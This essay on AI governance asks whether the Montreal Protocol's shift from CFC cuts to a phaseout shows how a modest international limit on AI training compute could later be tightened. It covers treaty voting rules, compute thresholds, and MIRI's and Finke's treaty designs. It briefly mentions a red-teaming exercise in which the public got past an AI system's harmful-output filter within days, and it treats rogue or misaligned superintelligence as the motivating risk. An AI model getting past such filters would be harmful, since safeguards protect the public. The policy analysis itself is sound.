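# The Montreal Protocol's path from partial cuts to phaseout as a model for limits on AI computing power

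## The ozone treaty and the idea of limiting AI computing power

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It first required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best known of these chemicals. Within five years the treaty's members had replaced the halving with a phaseout, a reduction to zero apart from exemptions. People who want governments to restrict the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite the Protocol because of how quickly it changed. Some of them think a complete halt is out of reach for now, and ask whether a modest limit on the computing power used for AI could be tightened in a similar way.

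### CFCs and ozone

CFCs are man-made compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists invented them in 1928 to replace hazardous substances in household refrigerators, and by the middle of the century manufacturers were using them in air conditioners, plastics and aerosol sprays, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). They do not burn and hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen. Because of the same stability, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres that holds most of the planet's ozone.

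In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens there. Strong ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and then loses it again to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, and the cycle starts again. A single atom can repeat the cycle tens of thousands of times before another reaction binds it into an inert compound, so a small quantity of CFCs destroys a great deal of ozone.

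Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. Winter there is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from its inert compounds just before the spring sunlight returns. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, emphasizes the role of the polar vortex, a seasonal wind that circles the continent and traps the cold air the clouds need. The result is the ozone hole, a deep thinning of the ozone layer that appears each southern spring. British scientists reported it in 1985. Ozone filters out ultraviolet-B radiation, so its loss causes more cataracts and skin cancers in people and harms plants and marine life.

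### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments had started talking before anyone knew about the ozone hole. In 1977, a meeting convened by the UN Environment Programme agreed on a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, and in January 1982 a working group of technical and legal experts began drafting a treaty. The experts could not agree on controls and instead produced a framework, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which states adopted in March 1985. The Convention obliged states to cooperate on "agreed measures, procedures and standards" and to develop protocols later, but it did not require any cuts. Six countries, including Canada, Sweden and the United States, pressed for a companion resolution that called for talks on a binding protocol.

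Those talks ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987. Each developed country that joined the Protocol as a party accepted a binding control schedule, which set dated limits on its production and consumption of each chemical and would cut CFCs to half of their 1986 level before the end of the century. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its target by closing its own factories and buying abroad. Developing countries with low CFC use per person, known as Article 5 countries, received later deadlines. The parties also agreed to report their figures every year, to restrict trade with non-parties, and to review the controls at least every four years.

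### The ozone layer in 2026

Every country has since joined the treaty. At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, said 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. Levels in the atmosphere fall far more slowly than production. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared.

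The standard source on ozone recovery is the Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion, which WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, if current policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA has posted the Executive Summary of the next edition on its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page, which gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report.

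The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress, as the last two years show. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and said the ozone layer was still on course to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their peak.

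The remaining problem has more to do with the treaty's text than with the weather. The Protocol exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of feedstock production would escape into the air and that production would decline. They report that real emissions are much higher than this implied. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the projected delay to full recovery at about seven years. The delay matters, but it is modest compared with the decades of growing damage that the treaty prevented.

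### Why computing power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Developers train such a model by passing an enormous amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and changing the numbers slightly after each batch so that the network's predictions improve. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast the hardware runs.

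Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 more than 300 years. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days at full speed, and much longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

Most people who worry about dangerous AI would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt to advanced AI development, states the same preference. It limits computing operations instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while operations are fairly easy to define and measure.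 A developer has to know the rough size of a training run in advance to book the chips, so an inspector can in principle know it too.

Computing power is also an attractive target for limits because it depends on chips that use a lot of electricity and come from few companies. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, Aaron Scher (2025) pointed out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and is difficult to hide. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds key machines for the fabrication. Scher speculated that about three factories in the world made all the processing parts of these chips. CFC production was concentrated as well. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of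 ozone-depleting substances when concern about the ozone hole began. Scher was unsure whether inspectors could find all the small data centres.

Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one every year because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on computing power.

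### Limits and reporting thresholds

A compute limit is a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Many existing rules contain a FLOP threshold, but it is not a ceiling. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report incidents, but may still train it. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order similarly required companies that built the most powerful models to share safety details with the government, until President Trump rescinded it in 2025. Grey and Segerie (2025) use the episode in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI risks, to show how a change of government can undo oversight.

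*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), named after the graphics processing units that AI developers use, covers eight proposals for international agreements. It separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals, those of Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre, give figures.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Hardware banned above | Training needs licence or monitoring above | Hardware needs licence or monitoring above |
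|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Scher | 10²⁴ FLOP | no figure | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The ceilings on training differ by a factor of a thousand, which suggests little agreement about where the danger begins. Al Ramiah would ban training at the same figure where the EU asks only for tests and paperwork. The caps on hardware speed also matter, because they set a minimum time for any given run, which leaves inspectors some time to notice it. Miotti's cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s equals about 10,000 H100 chips at their peak, and a developer at that speed would need more than three years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Aguirre's cap, the same run would take about four months.

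All four remain proposals. In December 2026 no binding international limit on AI computing power exists.

### The case for starting with a partial limit

According to Scher's talk, a full halt would require governments to ban large training runs, move AI chips into facilities that an international agency monitors, track every new chip from the factory, and forbid much AI research, since better algorithms would otherwise keep AI advancing. They would also need a plan for countries that refused to join. Scher described the methods for checking what chips are doing as early-stage research, and the research ban as a weak point because compliance would be hard to verify.

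Someone who accepts every argument for a halt may still doubt that Washington and Beijing will sign a treaty requiring one in the next few years. A partial limit would be a smaller commitment. States might agree to a ceiling somewhat above today's largest runs, or to a percentage cut in the computing power available for training, without restricting research. They would still have to count chips, declare data centres and admit inspectors, and those arrangements would be in place if they later wanted a lower ceiling. The hope is that the treaty's rules and incentives would act as a ratchet, making each tightening easier to adopt and hard to undo. The Montreal Protocol is the obvious case to study because its parties started with a cut that was too small and later moved to a phaseout.

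Scher's reason for wanting an early halt also counts against this plan. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the sensible thing is to brake because nobody knows how far away the edge is. A treaty that tightens over five or ten years makes sense only if the edge is further away than that. Ozone loss was gradual, and the atmosphere is repairing itself, so a weak first treaty allowed years of extra damage but did not destroy the ozone layer. If a misaligned superintelligence would be as irreversible as Scher fears, a weak first limit on AI might not leave time to strengthen it.

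### Who makes the comparison

The ozone treaty is a popular precedent in AI and other fields. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, drew lessons from it about accountability in cyberspace. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the aims of such agreements and exit from them, cites it along with arms treaties such as the 1922 naval treaty and the START agreements on nuclear weapons.

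Scher cites the Montreal Protocol only as evidence that governments have done comparable things before, alongside arms control agreements and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He concludes that a treaty on AI is not absurd, but says it would not be easy. His main reservation is about money. He put the market for CFCs at around $10 billion and the value of Nvidia's shares at $4 trillion. That 400-fold ratio overstates the gap because it compares the market for a product with the worth of a company. Scher himself guessed at one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. Even then, there would be far more money behind resistance to a limit on AI than there was behind resistance to limits on CFCs.

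Some people who come to AI from climate policy are more interested in the treaty's design. They contrast it with the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which a state can leave without penalty, whereas states that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. They also credit ozone scientists with giving policymakers specific, measurable indicators to act on. They would like thresholds for AI abilities to serve the same purpose, but concede that these are hard to set while the technology is changing so fast.

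Grey and Segerie argue that three conditions made the Protocol possible. These were a clear scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that dealt with who would bear the cost, including money and technology for developing countries. They think AI governance looks harder because the technology moves faster, the actors are more varied, and the competitive stakes are more immediate. However, their list describes the mature treaty better than the one states signed in 1987. The parties committed to covering developing countries' agreed extra costs only with the London Amendment of 1990. They therefore created at least one of the conditions after they had begun, which gives some encouragement to those who would start with a weak limit on computing power.

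## How a halving became a phaseout

The parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced their first limits on CFCs in London in June 1990, less than three years after agreeing on them, and replaced them again in Copenhagen in November 1992. Governments did not have to ratify either set of new CFC limits, because the original treaty included a procedure for changing them. Anyone who would accept a weak first limit on AI computing power in the hope of a stronger one later is relying on some equivalent of that procedure.

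### What counts as a ratchet

A ratchet makes each tightening of a limit easier to adopt and hard to undo. The ozone negotiators used several gentler methods for problems that governments were not ready to solve.

The Vienna Convention was a framework convention that left the hard obligations for later, so a state could double its CFC production and still comply. A review clause requires the parties to meet on a schedule and reconsider their rules, but the old rules stay in place if they cannot agree on new ones. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons hold a review every five years but, as MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, have never amended the treaty.

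Governments can set an ambitious target in a voluntary pledge because nobody can enforce it. In Helsinki in May 1989, more than eighty governments, including some that had not joined the Protocol, agreed in principle to phase out CFCs by 2000 at the latest. Gallagher (1992) recounts in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* that a working group met four times over the following year and that delegates found it difficult to turn the pledge into treaty language. The Helsinki date became binding only in London.

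The Montreal Protocol's binding limits were already in force when the parties reconsidered them, and a large enough majority could change the limits for everybody. The 1987 preamble also named elimination of the chemicals as the ultimate objective, although nobody had agreed on a date.

### Three versions of the CFC schedule

The table shows when developed countries had to meet each limit, given as a percentage of their 1986 level. The limits apply separately to consumption and production. The dates come from the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), which reproduces the original text, and from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

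| Limit, as a share of the 1986 level | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (freeze) | mid-1989 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 80% | July 1993 | dropped | none |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | dropped |
| 25% | none | none | January 1994 |
| 15% | none | January 1997 | dropped |
| 0% (phaseout) | none | January 2000 | January 1996 |

The halving in the 1987 treaty never took effect. The parties brought it forward by three and a half years in London, then dropped it in Copenhagen. Developed countries instead had to follow a freeze until the end of 1993, a 75 per cent cut for the next two years, and a full phaseout after that.

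The London schedule was stricter overall, but it left out the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993, so for eighteen months it would have let countries use more CFCs than the old schedule did. The tighter limit for 1995 would have made up the difference by the end of that year. The Copenhagen schedule replaced the London schedule before the gap could matter much.

Limits on halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, tightened even more sharply. The 1987 text only required a freeze starting in 1992. The London schedule set a phaseout for 2000, and the Copenhagen schedule moved it to 1994.

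According to UNEP's official lists, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* and *Amendments*, the parties revised the limits on other chemicals at six later meetings. Many of the changes concern HCFCs, weaker ozone destroyers that industry adopted in place of CFCs. The parties had brought HCFCs under control in Copenhagen. The entries for 1997 to 2007 follow the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

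- Vienna, 1995: the parties adjusted the limits on several groups of chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide.
- Montreal, 1997: they set a phaseout of methyl bromide for 2005 in developed countries and 2015 in developing ones.
- Beijing, 1999: they tightened controls on the production and trade of HCFCs and added a further chemical, bromochloromethane.
- Montreal, 2007: they sped up the phaseout of HCFCs in both groups of countries.
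- Kigali, 2016: they agreed to phase down HFCs, substitutes that do no harm to ozone but warm the climate.
- Quito, 2018: they allowed small amounts of HCFCs for a few more uses, such as servicing existing fire-fighting equipment.

### How an adjustment becomes binding

An adjustment is a change to the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Under Article 2(9) of the 1987 text, the secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must then make every effort to reach consensus, and if they fail, they may vote. Under the 1987 rule, a proposal passed with two-thirds of the parties present and voting, as long as those parties accounted for at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals.

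The new limits bind every party, including any that voted against them, six months after the parties are notified by the depositary, which keeps the official text. The secretariat circulated drafts of the London limits in December 1989, the parties agreed to them in June 1990, and the new CFC limits bound every party from March 1991.

A government outvoted on an adjustment could escape it only by leaving the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the Protocol allows withdrawal only after four years and that no party has ever withdrawn. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the vote has mattered only as a threat. A government that knew it could be outvoted had less reason to hold out, though it is hard to say how much this mattered in London or Copenhagen, where most large producers already wanted a phaseout.

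Under Article 2(4), the cut to 50 per cent would take effect in 1998 unless the parties voted to stop it. Stopping it required the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption. A side with two-thirds of the votes and 60 per cent of consumption could therefore deepen the cuts for everybody but could not cancel the halving.

This is the clearest legal ratchet in the original treaty, but it covered only that one step. Article 2(9) refers to "adjustments and reductions" and does not restrict adjustments to cuts, so the parties could in principle loosen a limit by the same procedure. They did so in a small way when they dropped the 1993 step and again in Quito. They usually tightened limits because, once industry had moved to substitutes, few governments had any reason to ask for CFCs back. The London text also committed the parties to a review in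 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule".

The treaty also let any country go faster than the common schedule. By the London meeting, according to Gallagher, the European Community and several individual states had adopted measures stricter than the 1987 text required.

### A new voting rule, and the slower route

UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* changed the voting rule. It kept the two-thirds majority but replaced the condition about consumption with a requirement for a majority of the Article 5 countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

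Under the old rule, a few large consumers could together block a proposal if they accounted for more than half of all consumption. Under the new rule, they needed half of the developed countries on their side, and no single country could block a proposal. Developing countries, which used few CFCs, gained a veto as a group. If 40 developing and 20 developed countries vote, a proposal needs 40 votes, including at least 21 from developing countries and at least 11 from developed ones. It would fail if every developing country voted for it but no developed country did.

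An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a chemical, and binds only the states that ratify it. Each government follows its own ratification procedure, which in the United States requires Senate approval, and the amendment comes into force only after enough states have ratified it. The London Amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and further CFCs, came into force in August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustments from the same meeting.

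The 1987 text offered a faster way to add chemicals. Under Article 2(10), a decision to add a substance would take effect if two-thirds of the parties voting accepted it, whatever their share of consumption. The London Amendment deleted that rule, which left additions to the ordinary amendment process. The parties therefore made the treaty harder to extend at the same meeting where they made it much stricter. They did give states a reason to ratify, because a state that had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical would count as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

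If an AI treaty capped training compute, a treaty body could lower the cap by adjustment. Limiting something the treaty didn't already cover, such as the computing power used to run models after training, would probably require an amendment. If developers found a way to make dangerous progress outside the original definition, countries would have to use the slower amendment process when they most needed to act quickly.

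### What zero allowed

The Copenhagen phaseout let developed countries keep producing CFCs, up to 15 per cent of their 1986 level, to meet the basic needs of developing countries. It also exempted uses the parties agreed were essential. The London schedule had such an exemption for halons but not for CFCs. The parties used the CFC exemption mainly for asthma inhalers, a small use with no ready substitute. Copenhagen brought the phaseout forward four years, to 1996, and the parties plausibly could not have agreed on that date without the exemption.

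Methyl bromide tested the exemption clause much harder. Farmers inject it into the soil to kill pests before planting, and many had no comparable substitute. The phaseout agreed in 1997 for developed countries exempted "critical uses", which each government had to nominate for the other parties to approve.

In February 2003 the United States asked for an exemption to use about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for sixteen purposes. Two expert groups assessed the request, but the parties deadlocked over it in November. An extraordinary meeting in March 2004 allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, the year the ban was due to begin. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from stocks. By 2006 US use had fallen to less than 39 per cent of its 1991 level, but the exemptions continued until 2016, and the phaseout took more than a decade longer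 than scheduled.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued over the exemption for 2005. In decisions of 1997 and 2004, the parties had set conditions on critical uses, under which governments were to take all feasible steps to minimise the use and to take existing stocks into account. NRDC argued that the EPA had permitted the maximum amount of new production without subtracting the stockpile, whose size the agency declined to disclose. An expert for NRDC estimated that the new production would lead to more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

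NRDC lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), where the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree" because the treaty left the details to later meetings. They compared it to a treaty on saving fuel, under which officials from the member countries later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody would think the officials had changed American law. If later decisions did count as law, the court added, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent, and either would raise serious constitutional problems.

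The ruling covered decisions but not adjustments. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, so a tighter schedule enters American law through a statute Congress has already passed. The court's constitutional concern might apply to adjustments too, since the Senate does not vote on them either, but neither side raised the point. Congress can also limit which adjustments take effect this way. After the parties agreed in 1997 to phase out methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. As written, that provision would have kept the EPA from adopting any later tightening for methyl bromide.

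The 2016 Kigali Amendment requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries to cut them by 80 or 85 per cent in the following decade, but it sets no date for ending the rest. The parties had nearly thirty years of experience with phaseouts by then and still chose a phasedown. Even that required an amendment, because HFCs were not on the treaty's list. The parties may yet tighten the limits, but phasing out CFCs did not by itself lead them to phase out HFCs. A partial limit on computing power could realistically also stop at an 85 per cent cut.

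### AI proposals that start strict

Most detailed proposals for an AI treaty run in the opposite direction, starting with a severe limit and setting out how governments might loosen it once AI is safer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examines how that loosening might work. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed an agreement capping training compute, while some states outside it could still develop advanced AI. In this scenario, the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so a state that breaks the rules mainly risks its reputation.

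A relaxation condition must be met before the ceiling rises. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases, the last of which would effectively end the treaty. The paper rates seven approaches on four qualities: accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether AI has become safer), verifiability (how clearly everyone can tell that the condition holds), sovereignty (how much freedom each government keeps), and precedent (how well similar clauses have worked before).

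| What would allow the limit to rise | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
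| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that governments specify later | not rated | not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, which Finke puts first among the four qualities, but it is also the hardest to write down. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the council and resent being overruled. A technical test would be more objective, though Finke's example shows how fragile it could be. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a filter on an AI system, and none found a way to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

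The other conditions also have problems. With a fixed time limit, companies that expect the treaty to lapse can stockpile chips and prepare to race on the day it ends. If lifting the limit depends on an absence of incidents, anyone who wants to keep the limit has a reason to cause one.

Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. The ceiling would apply at once, and the agreement would end after five years. In that time a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the ceiling, which would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. About 70 per cent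 of the 86 agreements in an earlier study have longer notice periods.

Finke's plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention, which also left the details to a later stage. It puts the restrictions first and defers the conditions for lifting them, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. That is a sensible change, but the plan lets a state that wants the ceiling gone refuse every proposed condition, decline the extension and wait for the ceiling to expire. Under the 1987 treaty, the halving would go ahead if negotiators failed to agree. The recommended terms also include no way to lower the ceiling, although Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed one.

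MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, and very few people can change its limits. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, makes all major decisions by consensus. A technical body under the council tests new models and can propose different thresholds, but either council member can veto its proposals. The technical body's head, the Director-General, can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other countries can recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them, and an amendment takes effect for everyone once the council agrees.

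The draft also includes a staged path to the treaty, which MIRI's researchers present as hypothetical. The first stages consist of joint declarations, secure communication lines, annual confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. A ban on large training runs comes up for negotiation only in the third stage, and the treaty follows in the fourth. No stage sets a partial limit that is later tightened, so the path resembles going straight from the Vienna Convention to the Copenhagen phaseout.

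### Thresholds that officials can already change

Two current laws show how an adjustable number works in practice, although neither caps training. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings the extra duties described earlier. According to the European Commission's page *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the figure as technology advances. It does so by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can reject.

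On paper, the European Commission can update its threshold faster than any Montreal Protocol procedure allows, since it needs no conference or ratification, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Dozens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

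The law also doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Steady improvement in algorithms is a reason to lower it. But if the purpose is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as ordinary models get bigger. The complaint that it is out of date because so many models are about to cross it is also an argument for raising it. An official who can move a limit in either direction will face pressure from companies to raise it, and the EU's experience so far gives little reason to expect the limit to tighten automatically.

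California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives officials less power. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Only the legislature can change them, so this review clause leaves the old figure in place if lawmakers do nothing.

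### Who would hold the votes

The Montreal Protocol's voting rules worked because no single country could block an adjustment. An AI treaty would start from a much more lopsided position, since the United States and China lead the field. Neither is likely to let other countries limit its training runs.

If the 1987 rule counted AI chips instead of CFC consumption, it would serve the United States but not China. Suppose the United States held 60 per cent of the chips covered by a treaty, China 20 per cent and everyone else the remaining 20. Nothing could pass without the United States, but the United States and its allies could outvote China, which would therefore have little reason to sign.

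The London rule looks more promising because it gave a veto to each of two groups with different interests. For AI, the natural groups would be the states that develop frontier models and the states that do not. But if the first group consists of the United States and China, a majority requires both, so the double majority gives each superpower a veto, as MIRI's draft does explicitly. If the group included other countries, the United States or China could be outvoted, so one of them would probably object.

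Each government's veto makes the first treaty's terms hard to change. MIRI's researchers count this as a strength, since short-term pressure could not easily weaken their treaty, and they are right about a treaty that begins with a near-total ban. But if the first limit were modest, either government could block every attempt to lower it, even as better algorithms made it less and less restrictive. The Director-General's emergency power would not help for long, because its thirty days are shorter than many large training runs and one government could end the emergency limit by withholding its approval.

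A treaty that gives two governments a veto could still tighten if its first text listed several future cuts, each taking effect on its date unless both governments agreed to cancel it. Either government could then keep a cut in place by refusing to cancel it. This is a stronger form of the rule in Article 2(4). The Director-General's emergency limits could work the same way and stay in force until both governments rejected them. The drawback is that governments would have to accept the later cuts when they signed, which is the commitment that a modest first step was meant to postpone. The negotiators of 1987 made such a commitment for a halving eleven years away, but left the phaseout as an aim in the preamble.

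After the NRDC ruling, a new threshold from an international council would probably not bind American companies by itself. Congress would have to pass a law adopting the council's future thresholds in advance, as the Clean Air Act did with adjustments. That law would likely face a constitutional challenge because so much money would be at stake, and a later Congress could freeze the thresholds as they stood on a chosen date, as Congress did with methyl bromide.

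Either government could also leave. If a country quit the Montreal Protocol, the remaining members would carry on without it and restrict its trade. An AI treaty that lost the United States or China would have little left to enforce. Under Finke's four-month notice period, a government that lost an argument over the ceiling could be free of it before a new data centre was finished. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and obliges the departing state to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. That would be a much stronger deterrent, if anyone could make the United States or China comply.

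## Why a 50 per cent cut was too little, and what a cut in compute would do

If the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987 had taken effect and never been replaced, the amount of CFCs in the air would have kept rising for more than a century. A fixed limit on computing power would work even less well for AI, because algorithms keep getting more efficient.

### Stocks and flows

A flow is an amount added or removed over a period, such as the CFCs that escape into the air in a year. A stock is the amount that has built up, such as the CFCs already in the air. The Montreal Protocol limited flows, but ozone damage depends on the stock. A bath with its tap half closed likewise keeps filling unless the drain removes at least as much water as the tap adds.

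For CFCs the drain is very slow. CFC-12, which manufacturers used mainly in refrigerators and car air conditioners, lasts about 100 years on average. A one-box model treats the whole atmosphere as a single well-mixed container:

yearly change in concentration = (emissions ÷ 21) − (concentration ÷ lifetime)

The concentration is in parts per trillion (molecules of CFC-12 per trillion molecules of air), and emissions are in kilotonnes (thousands of tonnes). The number 21 converts parts per trillion to kilotonnes. The atmosphere holds about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, so one part per trillion is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles of CFC-12, which weighs about 21 kilotonnes at 121 grams per mole.

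In the mid-1980s the world emitted roughly 430 kilotonnes of CFC-12 a year, and the concentration was around 390 parts per trillion. Emissions added about 20 parts per trillion a year and natural breakdown removed about 4, for a net rise of 16 or 17. The first assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, published in 1990, put the actual rise at 17 parts per trillion a year, so this crude model is good enough for this purpose.

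| Cut in emissions | Added per year | Removed per year | Net change per year | Level after several centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3.9 | +16.6 | about 2,050 |
| 50% | 10.2 | 3.9 | +6.3 | about 1,020 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 3.9 | +0.2 | about 410 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.9 | −3.9 | 0 |

Halving CFC-12 emissions would slow the rise in its concentration by more than half but would not stop it. The concentration would climb until breakdown matched emissions, at more than two and a half times its mid-1980s level. Holding it steady would take a cut of about 81 per cent, to 82 kilotonnes a year. CFC-11, the other main CFC, lasts about half as long, and by the same calculation a cut of roughly 70 per cent would hold its concentration steady.

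The 1987 treaty was weaker than an immediate halving because it phased in its cuts and let developing countries delay theirs for ten years. Its limits also applied only to new production, while old refrigerators and foams went on leaking. Even an 80 per cent cut would only have held CFC-12 steady, at a concentration above the one at which the ozone hole first formed.

Hoffman and Gibbs (1988) made a fuller calculation for the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Future Concentrations of Stratospheric Chlorine and Bromine*. They found that chlorine would keep increasing far into the twenty-first century even if every country joined the treaty. To stabilise it, the whole world would have to stop using CFCs and freeze its use of methyl chloroform, a solvent that the 1987 text did not cover. Their answer is stricter than the one-box model's because they counted chlorine from many chemicals,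 including some that the treaty did not limit. The report came out less than a year after the signing in Montreal and gave supporters of a phaseout a figure to cite.

### The harm each version would have prevented

Slaper, Velders and colleagues compared three scenarios in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (*Nature*, 1996). They estimated ozone loss from emissions, ultraviolet radiation at the ground from ozone loss, and skin cancer from radiation. With no restrictions, skin cancer incidence would roughly quadruple by 2100. Under the 1987 text, it would double by then and still be rising. Under the Copenhagen schedule, ozone would reach its minimum around 2000, and skin cancer incidence would peak about sixty years later at almost 10 per cent above its earlier level. The peak would come so much later because skin cancer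 depends on exposure over a lifetime.

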